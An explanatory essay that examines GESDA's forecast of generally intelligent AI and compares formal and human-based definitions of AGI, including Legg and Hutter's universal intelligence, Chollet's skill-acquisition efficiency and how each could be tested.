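# Generally intelligent AI as a forecast: defining and measuring adaptability, generalisation and common sense

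## The forecast and the words in it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers dispute exactly what that requires. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which can do only one kind of job, such as playing chess or sorting post. An AGI would also be able to do jobs that its builders hadn't anticipated.

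Descriptions of general intelligence tend to include adaptability, generalisation and common sense. Adaptability is the ability to make sense of a new environment or task and learn to handle it after encountering it. Generalisation (some texts say "generalisability") is good performance on cases that differ from those in a system's training. Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and events that most people supposedly share. Some forecasters expect AI systems to have all three properties, and some expect this in about 25 years. Anyone who wants to judge such a forecast has to work out what its terms imply.

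The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a Swiss foundation that began in September 2019 and tries to give diplomats and governments early notice of scientific advances. Its main publication is the Science Breakthrough Radar, which GESDA (2023) describes as a survey of emerging science at 5, 10 and 25 years. Each span is a horizon, the time a forecast allows for something to happen. One Radar entry, *Alternative AI*, mentions "generally intelligent AI systems that exhibit adaptability, generalisability, common sense and causal reasoning". Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, and what would follow from a change.

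### The sentence and its horizon

"Alternative" here means alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, in which a large neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) picks up statistical patterns from huge amounts of data. According to GESDA, deep-learning models need vastly more data and energy than people do, transfer knowledge badly between domains and cannot learn continuously. Several other approaches might fill these gaps. Neurosymbolic AI combines statistical learning with structured representations of prior knowledge, causal AI tries to identify cause and effect rather than the correlations deep learning finds, and Bayesian AI uses probability to handle uncertainty. None has been as successful as deep learning so far, and GESDA notes that many researchers expect larger deep-learning models to acquire the missing abilities anyway.

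Because of that disagreement, the forecast describes two scenarios. In the first, the scaling laws hold, meaning that models keep improving as developers add data, computing power and size, and alternative approaches become "intellectual backwaters". In the second, scaling runs into fundamental barriers, and the most advanced systems are likely to be complex assemblies of modules running very different algorithms. The sentence about generally intelligent AI applies only to the second scenario. There, GESDA claims that combining the best of the approaches "will make it possible to create" such systems, without claiming that anyone will have created one.

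The sentence appears under the 5-year horizon. It is also there in GESDA's *Advanced AI*, a table of horizons whose list of topics matches the 2023 edition. The separate *Alternative AI* entry has the same horizons, but its reworded introduction mentions a Google DeepMind geometry system, so it is probably from the 2024 edition. At the 25-year horizon in both versions, deep learning still dominates and draws resources away from its rivals, while cognitive science supplies "more clues about the missing ingredients behind general intelligence". This order is strange, because it puts the possibility of general intelligence within 5 years and more clues about its ingredients at 25.

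Somebody probably swapped the 5-year and 25-year texts. The 5-year text is headed "An entirely unpredictable era for AI achievement" and opens with a warning that predictions at this timescale are inherently unreliable, which is odd for the nearest of three horizons. In the same table, the entry on deep learning has almost the same warning under 25 years. GESDA's *Multimodal AI*, on systems that combine text, images and other kinds of data, also goes from fairly concrete expectations at 5 years to vaguer ones at 25. With the two texts switched back, the *Alternative AI* entry makes sense. Deep learning dominates for a while, scaling perhaps begins to peter out around year 10, and by year 25 the outcome is unpredictable.

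This is still an inference, and the rewording of the introduction did not change the order. In the versions from 2023 onwards, GESDA never printed the sentence at 25 years. Anyone who cites the Radar for "generally intelligent AI in 25 years" is citing a plausible correction of it. The 2023-era table contains a bolder 25-year forecast in its entry on deep learning. GESDA's contributors thought AI likely to reach "superhuman capabilities in all domains" by then if scaling laws hold. If the laws do not hold, they expected deep learning to remain a powerful tool and efforts to build general intelligence to turn to combining it with other methods.

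The 2026 edition, which GESDA (2025) released on 15 October 2025, drops the sentence. The edition's main AI entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, has four new sub-fields, and *AI foundations* replaces *Alternative AI*. The boldest 25-year expectations now concern embodied AI, systems that learn by perceiving and acting in an environment. GESDA expects these systems to have human-like abilities in manipulation and exploration, learn in real time, and experiment on their own to discover new skills. It also expects generative AI, which produces text and images, to show "adaptive creativity" in 25 years, AI systems in science to generate and test theories by themselves, and alignment with human values to be standard.

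The phrase "generally intelligent" has no successor in these horizons, though most of the properties do. They no longer arrive together:

| Property in the old sentence | Where it appears among the 2026 edition's AI horizons |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | 25 years: autonomous systems adapt as they work across diverse domains |
| Generalisability | 5 years: generative models begin to generalise more widely; 10 years: agents handle more tasks without prior examples |
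| Common sense | Nowhere |
| Causal reasoning | 5 years: more robust models display it; 10 years: it deepens; 25 years: grounding in the physical world makes it robust |

GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* mentions common sense only as something AI lacks. It says that today's AI finds correlations in data but has no "common sense" appreciation of causal relationships, and it gives no date by which this will change. It also says that it is "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next" in AI.

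### How GESDA compiles the Radar

The entries come from workshops. As GESDA describes its current method, an academic chair brings together leading researchers in a field for an online meeting of two to four hours. The participants know beforehand that they will discuss, over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, which breakthroughs lie ahead, what stands in their way, and when researchers might overcome those obstacles. Nobody attributes remarks to individuals. GESDA's writers turn the discussion into a brief, the participants review and edit it, and the chair signs it off.

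GESDA wants the meetings to produce a range of possible futures, not agreement on the most likely one, and its writers carry differing views forward without reconciling them. This is why *Alternative AI* puts two opposed scenarios under one horizon without indicating which is likelier. It is also why the entries have no probabilities and no resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. In *Getting Value from Science Anticipation*, an essay from the Radar's advisory board, Gluckman, Hengartner and colleagues wrote that the anticipated breakthroughs are neither an absolute prediction nor a vision of a desired future. The purpose is to start discussion. A list of possibilities can do that, but no one can score it, because nearly any outcome will match one of the scenarios.

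The Radar's contributor counts can mislead, because a single sentence in an AI entry probably rests on the views of a handful of people and a writer's summary of them. The 2023 edition had 848 contributors from 73 countries, but according to the breakdown in GESDA's *Executive Summary* (2023), 525 of them were survey respondents and only 265 took part in workshops, which covered dozens of topics. For the first edition, 104 scientists attended workshops on 18 topics, or about six per topic (GESDA, 2022).

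The survey gives each topic a score, which GESDA calls its Anticipation Potential. The score measures how much there is to gain from thinking about a topic now, not how likely the topic is to materialise. The scoring of expected dates shows the difference. In 2022 an earlier date raised a topic's score, but the current method raises it for a later date because GESDA reasons that a longer wait leaves more room to act. The 2022 sample was also small. GESDA approached 8,680 experts and 743 responded (it reports a response rate of 6.3%, but its own figures give 8.6%). It acknowledges that the respondents were mostly experienced researchers in Europe and North America and did not represent any defined group of experts.

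### The vocabulary of testing

A forecast about a property of AI systems needs a way to test whether a system has it. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples, called the training data.

A high benchmark score is hard to interpret if the training data included the test items or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. The system may be recalling answers, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it handles anything new. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep from the system and its developers until scoring. Ruling out recall is especially important when measuring generalisation. In an earlier introduction to AI, GESDA singled out the frequent failure of deep-learning systems to apply what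 they have learned to new situations.

A score also has to be compared with something. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The group has to be stated because a system can beat a random sample of adults but lose to specialists. Finally, a harness is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. One harness might let a model take notes and run programs, while another allows only a single typed answer. The same model can do much better with the first, so a score measures the model and harness together.

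### What researchers mean by the words

GESDA's entry does not define adaptability or generalisability. The best evidence on what researchers mean by such words is a survey reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 and drew 303 complete responses from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are deep-learning models that learn from large bodies of text.

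The team condensed a well-known collection of 72 definitions of intelligence, along with other literature, into ten criteria, each with a short working definition. Adaptability meant "making sense of new environments and/or handling novel tasks", and generalisation meant "successfully handling new types of data and situations". Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered for their own use of the word "intelligence", then those they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

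| Criterion | Chose it as part of intelligence | Thought LLM-based systems lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |

No other criterion reached 80%. The choices hardly varied by field, occupation or career stage, which is more agreement than the disputes over AGI would suggest.

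Generalisation and adaptability were also the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.451 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Combined with the shares in the table, that figure implies that about 93% of the people who chose adaptability also chose generalisation, compared with roughly half of everyone else. The correlation is between people's choices of words. Only tests on systems can show whether a system that generalises well will also adapt well. Some of the association could also come from overlap in the working definitions, since "novel tasks" and "new situations" are similar.

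The "lacking" column calls for more caution. About 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) as something LLM-based systems lack, though a chatbot plainly has no body. So an unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent thought the systems had that property. Højer and colleagues suspect that researchers hesitate to state definitively what current systems cannot do. The sample also leaned towards Western academics and people with an interest in the subject. Developers have since replaced the systems of that winter with much stronger ones, so the 54% and 55% reflect opinions about superseded models and are no guide to what AI lacks in December 2026.

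The survey provides reasonable evidence that researchers associate intelligence with adaptability and generalisability, two of the terms in the GESDA sentence, and it offers usable first definitions of both. The evidence for causal reasoning is weaker because the survey's criterion was logical inference in general. Common sense was not among the criteria. Most respondents (62%) did not believe that an adequate test of intelligence existed, and the most popular candidate, tests of generalisation, had the support of 37%.

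### What a forecaster has to decide

The GESDA sentence cannot yet be true or false because it leaves several things open. Anyone turning it into a forecast has to settle them.

- Whether to keep the condition. As written, the sentence applies only if scaling meets fundamental barriers. Should scaling succeed by itself, the world could contain a generally intelligent system and the forecast would lapse without having come true. Most people who repeat it presumably mean to drop the condition.
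- What has to exist. A laboratory prototype might satisfy "make it possible to create", and so might a convincing argument that somebody could build one. A working system that outsiders can test is a stricter demand and much easier to check.
- What counts as the system. GESDA's contributors had an assembly of modules in mind. The forecaster has to choose whether a lone model qualifies, or a team of models, and which harness the testers may use.
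- What each property means and which test stands in for it. The survey's definitions help, but "new" is ambiguous between new to the system and new to everybody. Formal definitions of general intelligence exist too, and they point to different tests. Common sense needs a definition from somewhere else.
- How much of each property is enough, and by comparison with whom. All of them come in degrees. A system might match specialists on unfamiliar puzzles and still misjudge an everyday situation that a child would understand, so the forecaster must also decide whether one system has to pass every test.
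- When the clock starts. Twenty-five years from the 2023 edition runs out in 2048, and from the release of the 2026 edition in 2050. The same words spoken in December 2026 run to the end of 2051. Taken as printed, the sentence in the 2023 edition has a deadline of 2028.
- Who will judge the result, and on what evidence. This has to be in writing before the answer is known, or each side will pick the test that suits it.

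## Defining general intelligence by goals achieved or skills learned

One well-known formal definition of general intelligence is based on the goals a system achieves, however it achieves them, while another is based on how efficiently the system learns. A 2026 proposal also emphasises learning but drops the word "general", on the grounds that nothing, including people, has general intelligence. The choice of definition matters to a forecaster because the same system could pass a test based on one definition and fail a test based on another.

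### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. Most of these describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings that nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them, such as a game or a puzzle.

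At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to find out what earns reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

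The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in view of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
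- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing an idealised computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
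- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Some environments must weigh more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to infinity. This doesn't settle which ones should weigh more, so Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward use of the razor. Giving simple environments more weight has the same effect, because an agent that expects simple patterns will be right more often in the environments that contribute most to its score.

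Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment could behave very elaborately and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Its weight would be small because it is complex, even though it is trivially easy.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, because that learner gains something in nearly every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment before each action, gets the maximum score, but no computer can run it. Human scores are unknown. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since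 much of the brain is specialised for processing its own senses.

### A toy case and the choice of language

Suppose there are only three environments. A coin game takes a one-bit program to describe, a maze two bits and a card game three (real programs would be far longer). Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A coin specialist that collects the full reward in the coin game and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that collects 0.6 of the reward in each environment scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, slightly more than the specialist.

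These program lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for shuffling and dealing, the card game might take one bit and the coin game three bits. The table adds a card specialist and covers three languages.

| Agent | Coin 1/2, maze 1/4, card 1/8 | Coin 1/8, maze 1/4, card 1/2 | Coin 1/2, maze 1/8, card 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin specialist | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
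| Card specialist | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Generalist | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.4125 |

Swapping the weights of the coin and card games reverses the order of the two specialists, although neither has changed. The generalist still scores highest because it gets the same result in every game, so swapping weights doesn't affect its score. The coin specialist overtakes it only if the coin game has more than 60% of the total weight, as in the last column, where the maze and the card game each need one more bit.

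Legg and Hutter had a partial answer to this problem. A program can translate one language into another, so changing the language can raise any environment's complexity by at most the length of the translator. But even a ten-bit translator allows a weight to shrink by a factor of 1,024, enough to change how agents rank. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

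Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the problem was worse than this if someone rigs the language. In one environment, the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or no reward at all. Some language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that language, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

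With a more elaborate version of the trick, they proved that any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score if the right language is chosen. They also proved that an AIXI built for one language can score almost zero in another. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One could object that nobody would choose such a language. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural and hope their results will help in the search for a natural one, but they report that a notable attempt by Markus Müller failed. They also considered allowing only languages that a short program can translate to and from a reference language, but the choice of reference language would still be arbitrary. In practice, a tester can reduce the problem by publishing the language beforehand and checking whether the ranking stays the same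 under another ordinary language. The score would still measure performance under a particular set of weights, and a critic could reasonably ask for different ones.

The weights remain disputed even when the language is fixed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that although almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, results in the rest determine nearly the whole score. A measure meant to be as broad as possible therefore depends mostly on short programs. The comparison with intelligence tests shows that people conventionally reward simple answers, but not that the situations an AI system will meet follow these weights.

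### Whether anyone could measure it

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random, but weakening the definition to fit the available tests would be a mistake, because someone could then construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

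They also sketch a practical test in which a tester would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. The test would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, such as Leonid Levin's, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to grade the letter-sequence puzzles in his C-Test, which he gave to people with sensible results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the full measure, which they describe as "only asymptotically computable", so estimates can approach the true value, but no one can say in general how close they have come.

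Incomputability is thus a manageable objection, since many useful quantities are only ever estimated from samples. The arbitrary weights are a bigger problem, because a larger sample does not correct them.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

A hypothetical machine consists of an absurdly large table that stores a good action for every situation a test could present. Legg and Hutter accept that it would have high universal intelligence, and say they don't care how an agent gets its results. Some readers will find this plainly wrong. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a reason to agree with those readers, which is that whoever filled in the table did the intelligent part.

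François Chollet, who was then at Google, argues that developers can give a system skill without making it good at learning, either by building the solution in or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays that well must be good at learning, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

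So Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. It always applies to a stated range of tasks, which he calls the scope. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the courses of practice that the system might go through, and then over all tasks in the scope. Courses of practice that don't bring the system up to the required skill count for nothing, so an unreliable learner loses marks. Chollet measures the three less familiar quantities as shares of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

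- Priors are the share of that solution already present in the system before practice begins. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, added up step by step. Information that it has already absorbed doesn't count again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, even with the initial system and a program that handles all the practice cases perfectly.

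A rule that fits the examples a system has practised on can fail on a new one. For example, if the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", a very short rule that fits both is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a system which only ever finds the simplest rule for past data can succeed only where generalisation difficulty is zero. He therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who treat a preference for simple hypotheses as a mark of intelligence.

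Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task from the same practice material. The fast one has learned enough after 10 steps and the slow one after 100. Suppose also that each step that counts supplies 0.01 of the solution. The table adds a third system, whose developer has built in 90% of the solution. The table leaves out the task's value and the skill reached, which are equal for all three.

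| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Slow, 100 steps | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Answer mostly built in | 0.9 | Very little | 0.1 at most | 0.11 at most |

All three systems would get the same mark on a test of final skill. If they were ranked by learning time, the third would come first or tie with the fast learner. But it comes last on Chollet's measure, because it had little left to work out.

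Because the formula uses program lengths, it shares two of universal intelligence's weaknesses: nobody can compute it exactly, and its values depend on the choice of programming language. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition, and he expects developers to work with approximations. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, raises doubt about whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, while accepting that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, but a forecaster can still use the measure to judge whether a system is adaptable without settling what intelligence is.

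### Grades of generalisation, and new to whom

Chollet also supplies a scale for the loose word "generalisation".

- With no generalisation, nothing is uncertain. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position is an example.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones.
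- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers couldn't foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. Chollet's examples in 2019 were people and possibly other intelligent species. He calls it "generality" when the scope is the range of tasks within human experience.

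In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. That judgement is too old to apply to the systems of December 2026, but the scale still shows how much a forecast of "generalisability" can vary. For example, AI systems routinely achieved local generalisation long before anyone forecast it for 2050.

He then distinguishes cases that are new only to the system from cases that are also new to its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a familiar type of IQ puzzle, works out the trick and writes it into a program. The program can solve puzzles it has never processed before, so it generalises in the weaker sense, but the engineer worked out how to solve them. Only a puzzle that the engineer couldn't have prepared for would test the program's own ability.

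This resolves the ambiguity of "new" for a forecaster but makes testing harder. The test must use held-out tasks, and tasks are no longer held out once they are published. Chollet's ARC puzzles, from which the ARC-AGI tests were developed, include a private set for this reason.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. The system need not start with any of these skills, and it may consist of many specialised parts.

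Goldfeder and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They argue that people find walking and seeing easy because their ancestors' survival depended on these skills, and that people mistake this ease for general ability. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet ordinary chess programs are much better than he is, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than other people.

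Chess is a weak example of narrowness, though, because it shows a low ceiling on how well people play, not on how many things they can learn. It is arguably evidence of breadth, since people learned to play chess without having evolved to do so. Chollet had already given better examples. People are remarkably good at finding short routes between points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. They can manage puzzles about packing shapes in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are helpless in four. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, far beyond what evolution prepared the body for, but would still die almost anywhere in the universe other than Earth.

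Two arguments support the wider claim that no intelligence can be fully general. The first is the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of learning or searching beats any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. The second, from Goldfeder and colleagues, is that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Together these rule out a finite system that excels at everything, but not one that is good at the tasks that actually arise. The problems people meet are not an equal-weight sample of all possible problems, and many of them share structure, so practice at one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge such transfer, but warn that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity.

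Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim about humans in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argued that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits. A forecast should account for limits on time and memory, because it concerns systems that people will build and test.

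### The charges against the older definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of general intelligence to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They fault Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But the measure is a scale with no pass mark, so it can compare systems even if none can score perfectly. Legg and Hutter explicitly deny that the "no free lunch" theorem applies, because they give simpler environments more weight. This weighting also weakens the objection about finite resources, since an agent can do well by concentrating on those environments.

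A further complaint, that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability, is only half fair. Their agents start without knowing what earns reward, and total reward in each environment is limited, so a slow learner misses some of it. Legg and Hutter say that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. They deliberately leave out how much computing power an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

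Chollet is accused of inconsistency for describing human intelligence as general "in a limited sense". He can answer that he never claimed more. He rejects universal intelligence as a goal, ties every measurement to a stated scope, and calls human intelligence "highly specialized" himself. The word "general" also need not mean universal, since a general hospital treats many conditions but not all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that their definition is closest to his, but they object to the word "general" and to his view that testers should measure progress against human intelligence.

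Their own definition is also hard to assess. It excludes useless tasks, but they leave "utility" undefined and say that others can debate it. Until someone settles this, testers won't know which tasks count. They object to human yardsticks, yet their definition refers to exceeding humans and so needs a human baseline. Speed is also ambiguous, because a system can learn a task in a few hours but need many examples to do it. Speed alone can also reflect what the developer supplied, as the learner with the built-in answer shows. Chollet corrects for priors to address this problem, but the 2026 metric has no equivalent correction.

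Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accounts for the developer's contribution differently, by counting the settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, that a person has to choose before the system will work on a new task. A system with fewer settings counts as more adaptive. Settings are easy to count but measure adaptability only indirectly, since a system could need no adjustment and still learn slowly.

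### What a tester would measure

The three definitions lead to different experiments, and each leaves different decisions to the tester.

| Definition | What the tester records | What the tester must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Total reward in a large sample of environments, weighted by simplicity | The language for describing environments, and a computable stand-in for complexity |
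| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Experience needed to reach a set level of skill on tasks new to system and developer | The scope, the skill level, and the prior knowledge allowed |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Time from first meeting a task to outperforming people at it | Which tasks are useful, which people to beat, and the unit of time |

To measure universal intelligence, the tester also has to reset the agent between environments if they come in a predictable order. Otherwise, the agent may learn the order instead of the tasks. Tests of superhuman adaptable intelligence need a different threshold for tasks that no person can do, because there is no human performance to exceed.

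The hardest practical problem in measuring the skill-acquisition efficiency of current systems is establishing what they already know. Chollet acknowledges that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and basing tests on the knowledge that infants seem to be born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A language model trained on vast amounts of text starts with much more knowledge, and nobody can say exactly how much of it helps with a given puzzle. Testers can at least choose tasks on which that text is unlikely to help, and count the examples or attempts the system needs.

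The three definitions measure adaptability better than the other properties in the GESDA sentence. Skill-acquisition efficiency and superhuman adaptable intelligence measure it directly, while universal intelligence measures it indirectly, because slow learners miss rewards. None of the three scores common sense separately. Universal intelligence counts it only so far as it earns reward, and Chollet's tests treat part of it, the basic knowledge of objects and agents, as something every test-taker should already have.

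## Defining general intelligence by comparison with people

Companies and forecasters mostly define AGI by comparing a system with people rather than by using formal measures. Mark Gubrud did the same in the earliest known use of the term, in 1997. Writing about military technology, he described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews this definition and eight others, most of which compare AI with people.

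A definition based on comparison with people needs no programming language for describing environments and no estimate of what the system knew beforehand. But people and the things they do vary, so whoever writes the definition has several choices to make.

### Which people, which tasks and how well

"Better than humans" could mean better than the best person at each task, better than the average person, or better than someone picked at random (Fletcher and Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on ten abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one that requires an AI to beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill.

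Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so only literate, fluent speakers count when the task is writing English. This matters a lot for uncommon skills. The typical adult can't translate a Finnish contract at all, so even a bad machine translation is better than what the typical adult could do, though far worse than the median translator's work. The skilled-adult standard is also hard to meet across many tasks, because no one person is as good as the median translator, the median tax lawyer and the median programmer in their own fields. A system that met it on most tasks would have a broader range of skills than any person.

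Most definitions cover cognitive tasks only. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, does require it in one of his five proposed tests, which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counts only intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer", and acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs. Morris and colleagues also require metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. These tasks test adaptability, which a list of existing jobs might not.

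Definitions that don't require generally intelligent AI to do "all tasks" rarely specify what percentage it must do. Morris and colleagues hesitate to name one, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100, since people's abilities are uneven too. A percentage alone wouldn't be enough, because it depends on how someone divides work into tasks. Bookkeeping could count as one task or two hundred. Weighting tasks by wages would help, but would ignore everything people do unpaid.

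Definitions of general intelligence usually leave out cost. Under most of them, a system that matched a paralegal for $10,000 an hour would qualify, though no law firm would use it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Morris and colleagues want definitions to depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, since laws and customs can keep a capable system out of use. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but someone forecasting effects on employment should add a price ceiling.

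An average score can hide unreliable performance. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) summarises performance over a mix of tasks in two ways, as the average score and as the highest score that the system meets or exceeds on all but a permitted share of the tasks. A system that scores 0.8 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the rest. If the permitted share is 10%, the second measure gives 0.8 for the first system and 0 for the other.

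| Summary of performance | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score reached on at least 90% of tasks | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score reached on at least 80% of tasks | 0.8 | 1 |

The two systems have the same average. With the other summary, which system ranks higher depends on how many failures the tester permits.

### Definitions based on work and money

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how a system works inside and suggests something to measure. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and that a system has to be deployed before it produces any economic value. It is also unclear whether the charter covers physical work. Plumbing is economically valuable, but Morris and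 colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company didn't mean to include such work.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, removes that ambiguity in *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*. It defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. A system that does every short exercise well but fails at long projects therefore doesn't qualify.

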